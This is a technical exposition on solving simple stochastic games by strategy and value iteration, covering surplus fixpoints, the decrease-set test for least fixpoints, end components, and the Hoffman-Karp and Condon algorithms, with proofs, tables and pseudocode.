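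A permanent switch would thus lower Min's expected payout by 3/5, but the one-step comparison shows no reduction at all. Even a small chance of the game ending early would reveal the improvement. Suppose that each move from x to m had a 1/100 chance of ending the game with payoff 0. With Min still moving to the sink, x would be worth 0.99 · 4/5 = 0.792. Min would switch to x, and the next evaluation would give 1/5 everywhere.

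Max does not have this problem. Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki (2019), in *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with few Random Nodes faster using Bland's Rule*, call a strategy of Max stopping if play reaches a sink with probability 1 whatever Min does. Such a strategy is optimal if and only if Max has no node to switch. This fails for Min. In the small game, moving from m to the 4/5 sink also ensures that play ends whatever Max does, and it leaves Min nothing to switch, but the payoff is four times the value of the game. Max and Min differ because infinite plays have payoff 0, which is the best result for Min and the worst for Max. In the small game, Min's optimal strategy would let the token circle forever, so Max leaves the cycle to avoid a payoff of 0, and the token reaches a sink.

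Chatterjee and colleagues found the same obstacle in *safety games*, where one player tries to keep the token away from a bad node forever. This player is Min in a game where only the bad node has a positive payoff. In their example, the safety player can move from s₀ to s₁ or s₂, and both offer a 1/3 chance of staying safe. The chance at s₁ is 1/3 because the opponent, who controls that node, moves back to s₀, where the safety player currently chooses s₂. If the safety player switches to s₁, moving back no longer helps the opponent, who has to leave through another node, and the chance of staying safe rises to 2/3. One-step improvements are therefore not enough for the safety player, even when the players take turns.

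### Which loops cause the trouble

*Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2020) traces surplus fixpoints to *end components*. These are sets of nodes in which the token can stay forever under some pair of strategies, such as m and x in the small game. An end component can leave value iteration from above stuck at a surplus fixpoint without affecting strategy iteration, as one of the paper's examples shows. A Min node p has a Max node q as its only successor. At q, Max can return to p or take a random move, which leads back to q, to a sink of value 1 or to a sink of value 0, with probability 1/3 each. Both p and q have value 1/2.

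Value iteration that starts with 1 at both p and q stays there, because each node takes its value from the other. Strategy iteration from above finds 1/2 in the first round. Min has only one strategy, and evaluating it means computing μV_τ, the *least* fixpoint of V_τ, which counts an endless play as 0.

In general, a loop that follows τ at all its Min nodes cannot keep the values too high, because evaluating τ would have lowered them. If the procedure stops above the least fixpoint, the loop responsible must leave at least one Min node by an edge that τ does not use but that ties with τ's choice. In the small game, this is the edge from m to x.

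Adjé, Gaubert and Goubault (2008), in *Computing the smallest fixed point of order-preserving nonexpansive mappings*, work through a larger case. Their game has eight nodes, and its payoffs are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. Moves can also carry payments to Max. Min starts with the strategy of stopping the game at once at each of the four Min nodes, for a fixed payoff. The first evaluation already gives a fixpoint, but it is too high at half of the nodes:

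| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 50 | 47 | 46 | 41 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| True value | 48 | 47 | 46 | 41 | 48 | 70 | 48 | 48 |

At node 1, a Min node, stopping costs 50. Moving to node 5, a Max node, also appears to cost 50, because Max can return from there to node 1. Nodes 7 and 8 are averaging nodes that lead only to nodes 1, 5, 7 and 8, so they also get the value 50. If Min commits to moving from node 1 to node 5, Max can no longer collect the 50. Max's best way out of the loop is then to move from node 5 to node 2, which is worth 47 plus a payment of 1. The error is therefore 2, the difference between the 50 Min pays to leave the loop at node 1 and the 48 Max can get by leaving it at node 5.

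Adjé and colleagues developed their method partly for program analysis, where a least fixpoint describes the values that a program's variables can take. Earlier policy iteration algorithms for this, some by the same researchers, did not always return the least fixpoint either. Adjé and colleagues point out that working from above has the advantage of producing a safe upper bound in every round, so a user who interrupts a slow run still has a valid bound. In the small game, Min can hold Max to 4/5 by moving to the sink, but this is a poor guarantee when Min could hold Max to 1/5.

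Premature halts are common in some kinds of random games. Baldan and colleagues generated 1,000 games of each size, choosing the type of each node at random and giving the sinks random payoffs between 0 and 1. Strategy iteration from above got stuck at a wrong fixpoint 508 times in the games with 10 nodes, and between 727 and 777 times for each size tested from 20 to 100 nodes. A single run can get stuck more than once, so the number of games affected may be lower.

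Two random sink payoffs are almost never equal, so coincidence cannot explain so many ties. The small game suggests that they arise when Max's best move is to return to a Min node, because the Max node then gets the same number as that Min node, whatever the sink payoffs are. Any Min node that can move to such a Max node, while τ sends the token elsewhere, has a misleading tie.

The results were very different when every sink had a payoff of either 0 or 1. Strategy iteration from above got stuck 219 times in the games with 10 nodes, twice in those with 50, and never in those with 60 or more. Many more nodes had the value 0 in these games, and Baldan and colleagues suggest that this made it harder for Min to choose a bad successor. The values may still be wrong when the iteration halts, so their algorithm then tests whether the fixpoint is the least one. If it isn't, the algorithm lowers some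 of the values and resumes the iteration.

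## Testing whether a fixpoint is the least, and moving below one that is not

When Min has no choice left to switch, the values form a fixpoint a of V that lies at or above μV. We cannot compare a with μV directly, because we don't yet know μV. The test of Baldan and colleagues needs only a and the graph. It looks for a set of nodes whose values could all drop by the same small amount while the equations at those nodes still hold.

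*Fixpoint Checks and Computations for Behavioural Metrics and Games* (Eggert, 2023) gives an example with a single Max node x, from which Max can move back to x or to a sink with a small payoff ε. The equation x = max(x, ε) holds for every value of x from ε to 1. If x = 1, the value can drop to 0.99 and the equation still holds, because only the move from x back to itself supports the value 1. If x = ε, the value cannot drop, because Max can still get ε by moving to the sink.

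### The decrease set

In a larger game, a deletion procedure finds the nodes with this kind of slack. Call a successor of a Max node *best* if no other successor has a larger number under a, and a successor of a Min node best if no other has a smaller one. At a fixpoint, a best successor has the same number as the node itself. Start with the set of all nodes v with a(v) > 0, and apply these rules until none of them deletes anything:

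- delete every sink;
- delete an averaging node if any successor it reaches with positive probability is outside the set;
- delete a Max node if any of its best successors is outside the set;
- delete a Min node if none of its best successors is in the set.

The remaining nodes form the *decrease set* D. The rules follow from how the operations in V respond when some inputs drop by a small amount δ. A sink's payoff never changes. An average drops by the full δ only if all its inputs do, and a maximum only if every input that attains it does. A minimum drops by δ if at least one input that attains it does.

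A node that a rule can delete remains deletable as the set shrinks, so every order of deletion ends with the same set, the largest one to which no rule applies. Once a program has found the best successors, it needs to check each edge only once, as in the earlier search for nodes with payoff 0.

For the small game m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10, the procedure gives these results at three of the fixpoints:

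| m, x, r | Deletions after the sinks | Decrease set |
|---|---|---|
| 4/5, 4/5, 1/2 | r | m and x |
| 1/2, 1/2, 7/20 | r | m and x |
| 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | r, then x, then m | empty |

The node r is always removed first because it can move to the 1/5 sink. In the top row, x stays because its only best successor is m, and m stays because x, which ties with the sink as its best successor, is in the set. In the bottom row, m and r tie as best successors of x, so deleting r also removes x. Then m is removed too, because x was its only best successor.

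At the fixpoint in the top row, r is also too high (1/2 instead of 1/5), but it is not in the decrease set because it would drop by only δ/2 if m dropped by δ. So the set may not contain every node with a wrong value. If the set is empty, though, every value is right.

### Why the test is correct

The proof relies on V being *non-expansive*, which means that applying V never increases the greatest difference between two assignments. Suppose b exceeds a by at most d at every node. Adding d to every value in a raises each maximum, minimum and average by exactly d and leaves the sinks unchanged, so by monotonicity V(b) exceeds V(a) by at most d. The same holds with a and b exchanged.

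First, suppose that the decrease set D is not empty. Let a' be the assignment that results from subtracting a small δ > 0 from a at every node of D. Then V(a')(v) = a(v) − δ at every v in D:

- If v is an averaging node, all its successors are in D, so their average drops by δ.
- If v is a Max node, all its best successors drop by δ. If δ is small enough, no other successor overtakes them.
- If v is a Min node, at least one best successor drops to a(v) − δ, and no successor drops lower.

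At a node v outside D, V(a')(v) ≤ V(a)(v) = a(v) = a'(v) because V is monotone. So a' is a pre-fixpoint of V, and μV ≤ a' by the Knaster-Tarski theorem. Hence a is not the least fixpoint, and it exceeds μV at every node of D.

For the converse, suppose that a is not the least fixpoint. Write b for μV, let d be the largest difference a(v) − b(v), and let W be the set of nodes where this difference occurs. Choose δ > 0 so small that the difference is at most d − δ at every node outside W, and let c be the assignment a with δ subtracted on W. Then c exceeds b by at most d − δ everywhere. Since V is non-expansive and V(b) = b, at every v in W

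V(c)(v) ≤ b(v) + d − δ = a(v) − δ.

So when the numbers on W drop by δ, the result of V drops by at least δ at each node of W. This cannot happen at a node that one of the rules would delete from W. A sink would not drop at all, and neither would a Max node with a best successor outside W. An averaging node with a successor outside W would drop by less than δ. At a Min node without a best successor in W, the only successors that drop start above a(v), so the minimum stays above a(v) − δ. Since a(v) is at least d on W, the starting set contains W. No node of W can therefore be the first in W that the procedure deletes, so D contains W.

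At the fixpoint (4/5, 4/5, 1/2) of the small game, the differences from μV are 3/5, 3/5 and 3/10, so W consists of m and x.

Monotonicity alone would not be enough for this test. For example, let f be the function of a single number a that is 0 up to 1/4, 2a − 1/2 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 1 above that. It is monotone, with fixpoints 0, 1/2 and 1. Since f(1 − δ) = 1 for every δ up to 1/4, the test detects no slack at 1, although the least fixpoint is 0. This f is not non-expansive, because it maps 1/4 and 3/4, which differ by 1/2, to 0 and 1. If a non-expansive function has fixpoints 0 and 1, its value at 1 − δ is at most 1 − δ, so the test detects the slack at 1.

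Baldan and colleagues prove that constants, maxima, minima and averages are non-expansive, and that combinations of such functions are too. They also give a rule for how each building block passes on a small decrease, and the deletion rules for V follow from these. Eggert describes UDEfix, a tool in which users assemble their own functions from such blocks and test fixpoints. The test generalises an idea that Hongfei Fu introduced in 2012 for distances between the states of Markov decision processes.

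### Proving lower bounds

A variant of the test proves lower bounds on μV, which the Knaster-Tarski theorem does not provide. It works for any assignment a with a ≤ V(a), even if a is not a fixpoint. The variant starts with only the nodes v where a(v) is positive and equal to V(a)(v), and applies the same deletion rules. If no nodes remain, then a ≤ μV.

To prove this, suppose that a exceeds b = μV somewhere, and define d and W as before. At every v in W,

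a(v) ≤ V(a)(v) ≤ V(b)(v) + d = b(v) + d = a(v).

All these numbers are therefore equal, so W lies in the smaller starting set. By the same argument as before, the procedure deletes no node of W, so the remaining set is not empty.

For example, V maps (3/20, 3/20, 3/20) to (3/20, 3/20, 7/40) in the small game. The number at r rises, so r is not in the starting set. The successors of x, m and r, tie, so x is removed from the set, and then m is removed too. The set is now empty, which proves that all three values are at least 3/20.

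The variant can fail to recognise a valid lower bound. The assignment (1/10, 1/10, 0) is below μV, and V maps it to (1/10, 1/10, 3/20). The starting set contains m and x but not r. With r at 0, the only best successor of x is m, and that of m is x, so both nodes remain in the set. The values of m and x depend only on each other, as they do at a fixpoint that is too high, although here they are too low. In this case, applying V before testing helps, because (1/10, 1/10, 3/20) passes the test and lies above the original assignment, so both are lower bounds.

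### How far the values can drop

If the decrease set D is not empty, we can subtract some δ from the values on it and continue from a lower point. The proof above only required δ to be small enough. Two limits are sufficient:

- δ must not exceed the smallest value in D, so that no number becomes negative;
- δ must not exceed the gap, at any Max node in D, between the values of its best and next-best successors.

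The gap is measured between distinct values, so successors that tie for best count as one. If all successors tie, the node places no limit on the decrease. At averaging and Min nodes, the equation holds after any decrease within the first limit.

The second limit is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the next-best successor is also in D, it drops by δ too and cannot overtake the best one. Only successors outside D constrain δ, so the exact limit at a Max node v is the gap between a(v) and the largest value among them.

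At the fixpoint (4/5, 4/5, 1/2) of the small game, the smallest value in D is 4/5 and the gap at x is 4/5 − 1/2 = 3/10. Subtracting 3/10 at m and x gives the pre-fixpoint (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Subtracting 2/5 instead would give (2/5, 2/5, 1/2), which is not a pre-fixpoint, because Max could move from x to r and get 1/2. Subtracting 7/10 would leave 1/10 at m and x, which is less than the true value.

The same calculation works for the eight-node game of Adjé and colleagues. The four nodes whose values were too high form the decrease set, and the only limit on δ is the gap of 2 at node 5, so a single subtraction gives the true values.

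Eggert gives a more cautious bound that does not depend on D. It is the smallest positive value in the game or the smallest positive difference between any two values, whichever is smaller. In the small game the bound is 1/5, the payoff of the lower sink, and subtracting it gives (3/5, 3/5, 1/2), which is also a pre-fixpoint.

For non-expansive functions in general, there may be no such simple formula. Baldan and colleagues suggest a binary search for the largest permitted amount, but only up to the smallest value in D. Their example is a Markov chain with two states that lead only to themselves, with values 0.1 and 0.9, and a third state that moves to either of them with probability 1/2 and has value 0.5. No state ever reaches a sink, so the true values are all 0. Subtracting 0.1 everywhere gives a pre-fixpoint, and so does subtracting 0.9 if negative results are set to 0. But subtracting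 0.5 does not, because it leaves 0, 0.4 and 0, while the third state's equation requires 0.2. Permitted and forbidden amounts can therefore alternate beyond the smallest value, and a binary search there may go wrong.

### The complete procedure from above

After the subtraction, Min compares the successors again, now under a'. Let τ' be the strategy after the switches. As in an ordinary round, V_τ'(a') = V(a'), and V(a') ≤ a' because a' is a pre-fixpoint. Hence μV_τ' ≤ a', so the next evaluation is at or below a' and strictly below a on the whole decrease set. The strategy must have changed at some node, since evaluating τ again would return a.

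In pseudocode, the whole method is:

```
Switch(τ, a):
    for each Min node v:
        if some successor w of v has a(w) < a(τ(v)):
            τ'(v) ← a successor of v with the smallest number under a
        else:
            τ'(v) ← τ(v)
    return τ'

DecreaseSet(a):
    D ← all nodes v with a(v) > 0, except the sinks
    while D contains a node v such that
            v is an averaging node with a successor outside D, or
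            v is a Max node with a best successor outside D, or
            v is a Min node with no best successor in D:
        remove v from D
    return D

ValuesFromAbove:
    choose any strategy τ for Min
    repeat:
        a ← μV_τ
        τ' ← Switch(τ, a)
        if τ' = τ:
            D ← DecreaseSet(a)
            if D is empty: return a and τ
            δ ← the smallest of these numbers:
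                    a(v), for all v in D
                    a(v) − a(w), for all Max nodes v in D
                                 and successors w of v outside D
            a' ← a with δ subtracted at every node of D
            τ' ← Switch(τ, a')
        τ ← τ'
```

When the procedure returns, a is equal to both μV and μV_τ, so τ is an optimal strategy for Min.

The full run on the small game, starting with Min's move from m to the 4/5 sink, looks like this:

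| Step | m | x | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate τ(m) = the 4/5 sink | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 | no switch; D contains m and x |
| Subtract 3/10 on D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | m switches to x |
| Evaluate τ(m) = x | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | no switch; D is empty |

The subtraction breaks the tie at m. The sink still pays 4/5, while x has dropped to 1/2, so Min switches.

The run can also get stuck several times. Add a second loop to the small game, with a Min node n, a Max node y and an averaging node q:

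n = min(y, 3/10), y = max(n, q), q = m/2.

From q the token moves to m or to a sink with payoff 0, each with probability 1/2. Min again starts by moving to a sink from both m and n.

| Step | m | x | r | n | y | q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 2/5 | 2/5 | D contains m and x |
| Subtract 3/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 2/5 | 2/5 | m switches to x |
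| Evaluate | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | D contains n and y |
| Subtract 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | n switches to y |
| Evaluate | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | D is empty |

At first the loop between n and y is harmless, because Max prefers to move from y to q, which is worth 2/5. Correcting m lowers q to 1/10. Max then does better by returning from y to n, which creates a second misleading tie that a single test at the start could not have found.

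The size of δ does not affect correctness. If δ is tiny, Min switches at exactly those Min nodes in D where τ leads out of D, and moves to a best successor inside D instead. A program could make these switches directly and skip the subtraction. In the game with payoffs 1 and ε from the discussion of vicious cycles, if Min starts by moving to the sink with payoff 1, all three other nodes get the value 1. Baldan and colleagues note that any decrease up to 1 − ε is then valid. The largest decrease gives the true value ε immediately. After a decrease of 0.001, Min makes the same switch, and the next evaluation also gives ε.

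Evaluating the new strategy, however, is essential. Baldan and colleagues also describe a method without strategies, which alternates between value iteration and corrections of this kind. In the small game, it would continue from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to the next fixpoint, (1/2, 1/2, 7/20), subtract 3/20 at m and x, and so on. Each correction halves the distance between the value at m and 1/5, so the value never reaches 1/5. Strategy iteration needs only one correction because evaluating τ(m) = x solves the equations of the loop exactly.

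### End components in verification

Researchers in verification met the same obstacle when they tried to make value iteration converge from above. Their approach starts from the game's end components. In a Markov decision process where only Max has choices, Max can get from any node of an end component to any other, and so to the best exit. All its nodes therefore have the same value, and an algorithm can merge them into one before iterating. *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) explains that only one fixpoint remains after merging, so iteration from above converges to the correct values.

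*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2018), the earlier conference version, pointed out that merging can destroy information in a game with two players. Suppose that Max, at u, can move to v or to a sink with payoff 3/10, and Min, at v, can move to u or to a sink with payoff 1/10. The nodes u and v form an end component, since the players could send the token back and forth forever. But Max prefers the sink at u and Min prefers the sink at v, so the values are 3/10 and 1/10. These values are the only solution of the equations, despite the loop.

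If the payoffs of the two sinks are exchanged, the equations become u = max(v, 1/10) and v = min(u, 3/10), and any u = v from 1/10 to 3/10 solves them. The graph has not changed, so the graph alone cannot show whether an end component gives rise to multiple fixpoints. The decrease set, which also depends on the values, is empty in the original game and contains both nodes at the fixpoint u = v = 3/10 of the changed game.

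The verification algorithms therefore look for *simple end components*, in which all nodes have the same value. Which end components are simple depends on the values that the algorithm is trying to compute, so *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) proposes grouping nodes only temporarily, based on the current approximations. The algorithm then *deflates* each group by lowering the upper bounds of all its nodes to the value of Max's best exit, because Max cannot get more than that by staying inside. It ignores Min's exits because Min does not have to use them.

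In the small game, the best exit from the loop between m and x leads to r. At (4/5, 4/5, 1/2), deflating lowers both nodes to 1/2, as subtracting 3/10 does. In general, though, deflating sets a group of nodes to one common number, while the correction subtracts a common amount and preserves the differences between the nodes. The decrease set can therefore contain nodes with different values, such as the three states with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the Markov chain above. That set is not an end component, because the token leaves the middle state at once and never returns.

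The decrease set requires an exact fixpoint because its rules depend on exact ties, but deflating works with approximate bounds. This matters in *concurrent* games, where both players move at the same time and the values can be irrational. An example in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) has a state with value √2 − 1, about 0.414. Two other states start with an upper bound of 1, and deflating lowers both to their true value of 0.4. The upper bound at the first state then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and then to 0.42 in the next two steps.

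The procedure in that example also handles end components whose states have different values. It lowers the values of all states to that of the best exit, removes the states from which Max can secure that exit, and repeats this on the rest. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) replaces simple end components with "bloated" ones and deflates these recursively. It makes this replacement because good strategies in concurrent games may have to be random.

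Deflating does not work with every form of value iteration. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) studies a variant in which all nodes share one global upper bound. Lowering that bound for the nodes of one loop would lower it for all the others, so the algorithm has to search recursively for the best exits within each end component.

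## Iterating from below by switching Max's choices

The upward version of strategy iteration improves Max's choices instead of Min's. It needs no correction step, because it can only halt at the true values. But it is harder to prove that the values rise, and the method breaks down if Max changes a choice on a tie. In pseudocode:

```
ValuesFromBelow:
    choose any strategy σ for Max
    repeat:
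        a ← μV_σ
        for each Max node v:
            if some successor w of v has a(w) > a(σ(v)):
                σ'(v) ← a successor of v with the largest number under a
            else:
                σ'(v) ← σ(v)
        if σ' = σ: return a and σ
        σ ← σ'
```

Computing μV_σ includes the graph search for nodes where Min can hold Max to 0.

In the game m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10, suppose Max starts by moving from x to m.

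| Round | Max at x moves to | m | x | r | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | x, to r |
| 2 | r | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | none |

In round 1, Min keeps the token on the loop between m and x, so r is worth more than m and Max switches to r. In round 2, m and r have the same value, so Max keeps r and the run halts with the true values.

The larger game, on which iteration from above got stuck twice, adds the equations n = min(y, 3/10), y = max(n, q) and q = m/2. Iteration from below solves it with three evaluations and no corrections, even if Max starts with the worse choice at both x and y.

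| Round | x moves to | y moves to | m | x | r | n | y | q | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | n | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x, to r |
| 2 | r | n | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | y, to q |
| 3 | r | q | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | none |

At first Max has no reason to leave the loop between y and n, because q also has value 0. The switch at x raises the value of m, which raises the value of q, so Max switches at y one round later.

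### Why the final values need no test

For every σ, μV_σ ≤ μV. When Max has nothing left to switch, V(a) = V_σ(a) = a, so a is a fixpoint of V with a ≤ μV. Since μV is the least fixpoint, a = μV and σ is optimal.

Conversely, if Max can still switch at v, then V(a)(v) > a(v), so a is not a fixpoint. The run therefore stops exactly when a gives the values of the game.

### Why the values never fall

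Let a = μV_σ, and let σ' be the strategy after the switches. At a switched node v, V_σ'(a)(v) = a(σ'(v)) > a(σ(v)) = a(v). At every other node, σ' and σ agree, so V_σ'(a)(v) = a(v). Hence a ≤ V_σ'(a), that is, a is a post-fixpoint of V_σ'.

In the descent, the reverse inequality completed the proof, because the least fixpoint is also the least pre-fixpoint. Here the Knaster-Tarski theorem only gives a ≤ νV_σ', while the payoffs are μV_σ'. In the small game, a post-fixpoint can exceed the payoffs. If σ' moves from x to m, then (1/5, 1/5, 1/5) is a post-fixpoint of V_σ'. It lies below the greatest fixpoint, (4/5, 4/5, 1/2), but above the least one, (0, 0, 1/10).

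Baldan and colleagues mention another possible route, showing that μV_σ' is a pre-fixpoint of V_σ, but say that there is no straightforward way to do it. In fact the statement can be false. Suppose Max can move from a Max node u to a sink with payoff 1/10 or to one with payoff 9/10, and from a Max node v to u or to a sink with payoff 1/2. If σ moves from u to the 1/10 sink and from v to u, both nodes have value 1/10, and Max switches at both. Now u has value 9/10 and v has value 1/2. Applying V_σ to these values would raise v to the value of u, 9/10, so they are not a pre-fixpoint of V_σ, although both are higher than before. In the next round Max moves from v to u again.

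Their proof instead applies the post-fixpoint test from the previous section to a and V_σ'. The test starts with the set of nodes v where a(v) is positive and equal to V_σ'(a)(v). If the deletion rules remove every node from this set, then a ≤ μV_σ'. In V_σ', a Max node v has only one successor, σ'(v), so the rules delete v once σ'(v) is outside the set. Suppose a nonempty set D remains.

- D contains no switched node, since V_σ' raises the number there. So σ' and σ agree on D.
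- The rules for averaging nodes and Min nodes depend only on a and the graph. The rule for Max nodes also depends on the chosen successor, which is the same under σ' and σ. So no rule would delete a node of D if we ran the test for V_σ instead.
- D therefore lies in the decrease set of a for V_σ. But a is the least fixpoint of V_σ, so that decrease set is empty.

So D is empty, and a ≤ μV_σ'. In the first round of the small game, a is (0, 0, 1/10) and σ' moves from x to r. Only r has a positive number, and the rules delete r because it can move to the 1/5 sink.

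Let b = μV_σ'. Since a ≤ b and V_σ' is monotone, b = V_σ'(b) ≥ V_σ'(a) = V(a). So one round raises the values at least as much as one step of value iteration from a, and the value strictly rises at every switched node. The proof that a ≤ b also works if Max switches at only some of the nodes where switching would help, or picks a successor that is better but not the best.

### The same result in terms of plays

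A second proof, in *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* (Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki, 2021), shows more directly what could go wrong by connecting the old strategy to the new one through a series of mixtures. In the simplest case, the mixture σ_k follows σ' for the first k moves and σ from then on. σ₁ guarantees V_σ'(a), which is at least a. Each further move under σ' applies V_σ' once more, and by monotonicity the guarantee never falls, so every σ_k guarantees at least a.

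The strategy σ' never goes back to σ. It can earn less than σ_k only in plays that are still running after k moves. The probability of these plays tends to 0 as k grows, unless Min can keep the token in a loop forever. Such a loop doesn't matter where a is 0, because Max was guaranteed nothing there. The proof therefore has to rule out such loops only where a is positive.

Suppose that Max follows σ' and Min can keep the token in a set C, where it visits every node again and again. Take a node of C with the largest number under a. Because a ≤ V_σ'(a), the average number after the next move is at least as large. No node of C has a larger number, so every possible next node has the same number. The token visits every node of C, so repeating this argument shows that they all have the same number. But the token moves from a switched node to a node with a strictly larger number, so C contains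 no switched node. Then σ and σ' agree on C, and Min could already have trapped the token there when Max followed σ. So a is 0 on C.

### Why Max must keep the old choice on a tie

Both proofs require σ' to agree with σ wherever switching brings no strict gain. In the ascent, changing a choice on a tie can lower the values, whereas in the descent, keeping the old choice only prevented a program from alternating between equally good strategies.

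In the last round of the small game, m and r are both worth 1/5. If Max moves from x to m because of the tie, Min keeps returning the token to x, and the values fall back to (0, 0, 1/10). In the next round, r is better than m again, so Max switches back to r and the values rise to 1/5. A program that switches on ties would repeat these two rounds forever.

A strict improvement elsewhere in the same round doesn't prevent the damage, as Baldan and colleagues show with a game that has two Max nodes and a sink with payoff 1. From the first node, Max can move to the sink or stay put. From the second, Max can move to the first or stay put. Max starts by moving from the first node to the sink and staying put at the second:

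| Max's strategy | First node | Second node |
|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 1 | 0 |
| Switch only at the second node | 1 | 1 |
| Also stay put at the first node | 0 | 0 |

Moving from the second node to the first is an improvement. At the first node, staying put only ties with moving to the sink, because the node's own value is 1. That value comes entirely from the move to the sink, so if Max switches to staying put, the first node loses it and the second node loses its value too.

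Looking any fixed number of moves ahead doesn't reveal the problem, as the mixtures σ_k show. If Max stays at the first node for a thousand moves and then goes to the sink, the payoff is still 1. It is 0 only if Max stays forever. The same kind of tie that hid an improvement from Min in the iteration from above hides a mistake by Max here.

Baldan and colleagues call an improvement *stable* if it changes choices only where the one-step comparison shows a gain. Any improvement can be made stable by restoring the old choices at all other nodes, so requiring stability never prevents improvement. Auger and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of a better strategy. The new strategy must raise the value of at least one node without lowering any others, and it must keep the old choice at every Max node whose value has not changed.

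### Hoffman and Karp's algorithm

Hoffman and Karp designed their method for the endless games in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, where both players choose a move at the same time in each state. The two moves determine the first player's reward and the probabilities of the next state, and the payoff is the average reward per step. Because neither player sees the other's move before choosing, a good strategy may have to choose its moves at random.

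*Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues, 2012) describes the algorithm as two nested loops. The outer loop holds one player's strategy fixed, and the inner loop finds the opponent's best reply with a simplified version of Howard's policy iteration for one player. The result is an average reward g and a *relative value* h(i) for each state i, which measures how much better or worse it is to start there than elsewhere.

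The outer loop then improves the fixed strategy. At each state it sets up a one-shot matrix game with a row for each move of one player and a column for each move of the other. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected relative value of the next state. An optimal random choice in this game becomes the new choice at the state. If only one player has a choice at each state, as in a simple stochastic game, the matrix has a single row or column, and solving it means picking the best entry, which is the switching step.

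Hoffman and Karp assumed that the game is *irreducible*, meaning the token can get from any state to any other whatever strategies the players use. This excludes simple stochastic games, even when we rewrite them as mean-payoff games, because the token can never leave a sink. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* points out that a closely related assumption would make reachability games trivial. If the token can be made to reach every state from every other with probability 1, the value is 1 everywhere.

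Without irreducibility, some rounds may leave the average rewards unchanged. Akian and colleagues call these rounds degenerate and give an example in which a naive version of the algorithm cycles through the same strategies. Keeping average rewards from getting worse therefore does not prevent cycling, much as a tie in the small game can hide a loop. In a degenerate round, they compute the new relative values by reducing the old ones. Each round then improves either the average rewards or a secondary measure, so the algorithm cannot return to an earlier strategy.

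In 1967, Eric Denardo independently extended policy iteration to two-player games with discounted rewards. In the literature on simple stochastic games, though, "Hoffman-Karp algorithm" usually means any method that evaluates a strategy of Max and switches some or all of its improvable choices.

### Condon's version for stopping games

In a stopping game, V_σ' has only one fixpoint, so its least and greatest fixpoints are the same and a ≤ νV_σ' gives a ≤ μV_σ', which proves the ascent. Changing choices on ties can't lower the values either, but it can keep a program running forever.

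Condon's proof uses linear algebra, as Baldan and colleagues note. In a proof of this kind, we fix Min's best reply to σ' and let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between non-sink nodes. If u(v) is the expected payoff from moving straight from v into a sink, then the new values b satisfy b = Qb + u, while the old values a satisfy a ≤ Qa + u. Subtracting gives b − a ≥ Q(b − a), and applying this k times gives b − a ≥ Qᵏ(b − a). In a stopping game Qᵏ tends to 0 as k grows, so b ≥ a. If the token can go round a loop forever, Qᵏ does not tend to 0 and the argument fails.

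Condon also proposed an algorithm called Converge From Below, after showing that a simpler version was faulty. It appears to work on values rather than strategies, but Auger and colleagues show that it is strategy iteration in disguise. Each round has two steps:

1. Let Max play greedily with respect to the current numbers, and use a linear program to find the values when Min replies optimally.
2. Turn each Min node into a sink that pays the value just found, and solve the game that remains for Max.

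Ordinary switching uses values only one move ahead, while the second step chooses Max's moves all the way to the next Min node. In the small game, the algorithm starts with 0 at m, which makes r worth 1/10. Max therefore moves from x to r, and the first evaluation gives 1/5 everywhere.

Auger and colleagues obtain both methods from one general procedure. It redirects a chosen set of edges to new sinks, each of which has the current value of the node the edge previously led to, and then looks for a better strategy in the altered game. They prove that such a strategy is also better in the original game if it meets their condition on unchanged values. Redirecting every edge gives the Hoffman-Karp switches, and redirecting only the edges into Min nodes gives Converge From Below. This proves that both methods work in games that need not stop, whereas Condon's proof for Converge From Below assumed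 a stopping game.

### Starting from a strategy that cannot be trapped

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger deal with endless plays by controlling which strategy of Max their algorithm starts from. They study games in which Max tries to reach a target and both players may move at the same time. Their algorithm first finds the nodes where the value of the game is 0, which takes only a graph search. They call a strategy of Max *proper* if, whatever Min does, the token reaches the target or one of these nodes with probability 1. A stopping game is one in which every strategy of Max is proper.

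The run starts from a proper strategy and changes a choice only when this brings a strict gain. By an argument like the one about the set C above, the new strategy is also proper. This gives a third proof of the ascent, since Min can no longer profit from an endless play outside the nodes with value 0.

The strategy that chooses every available move with equal probability is always proper. If Min could keep the token in some set against this strategy, every Max move from that set would have to stay in it, so Min could keep the token there against any strategy and the value on the set would be 0. For turn-based games, the paper also constructs a proper positional strategy. The construction starts with a set containing the target and the nodes with value 0. It adds a Max node or an averaging node once any of its successors is in the set, and a Min node once all of its successors are. Max always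 moves to a successor that was added earlier or was in the starting set.

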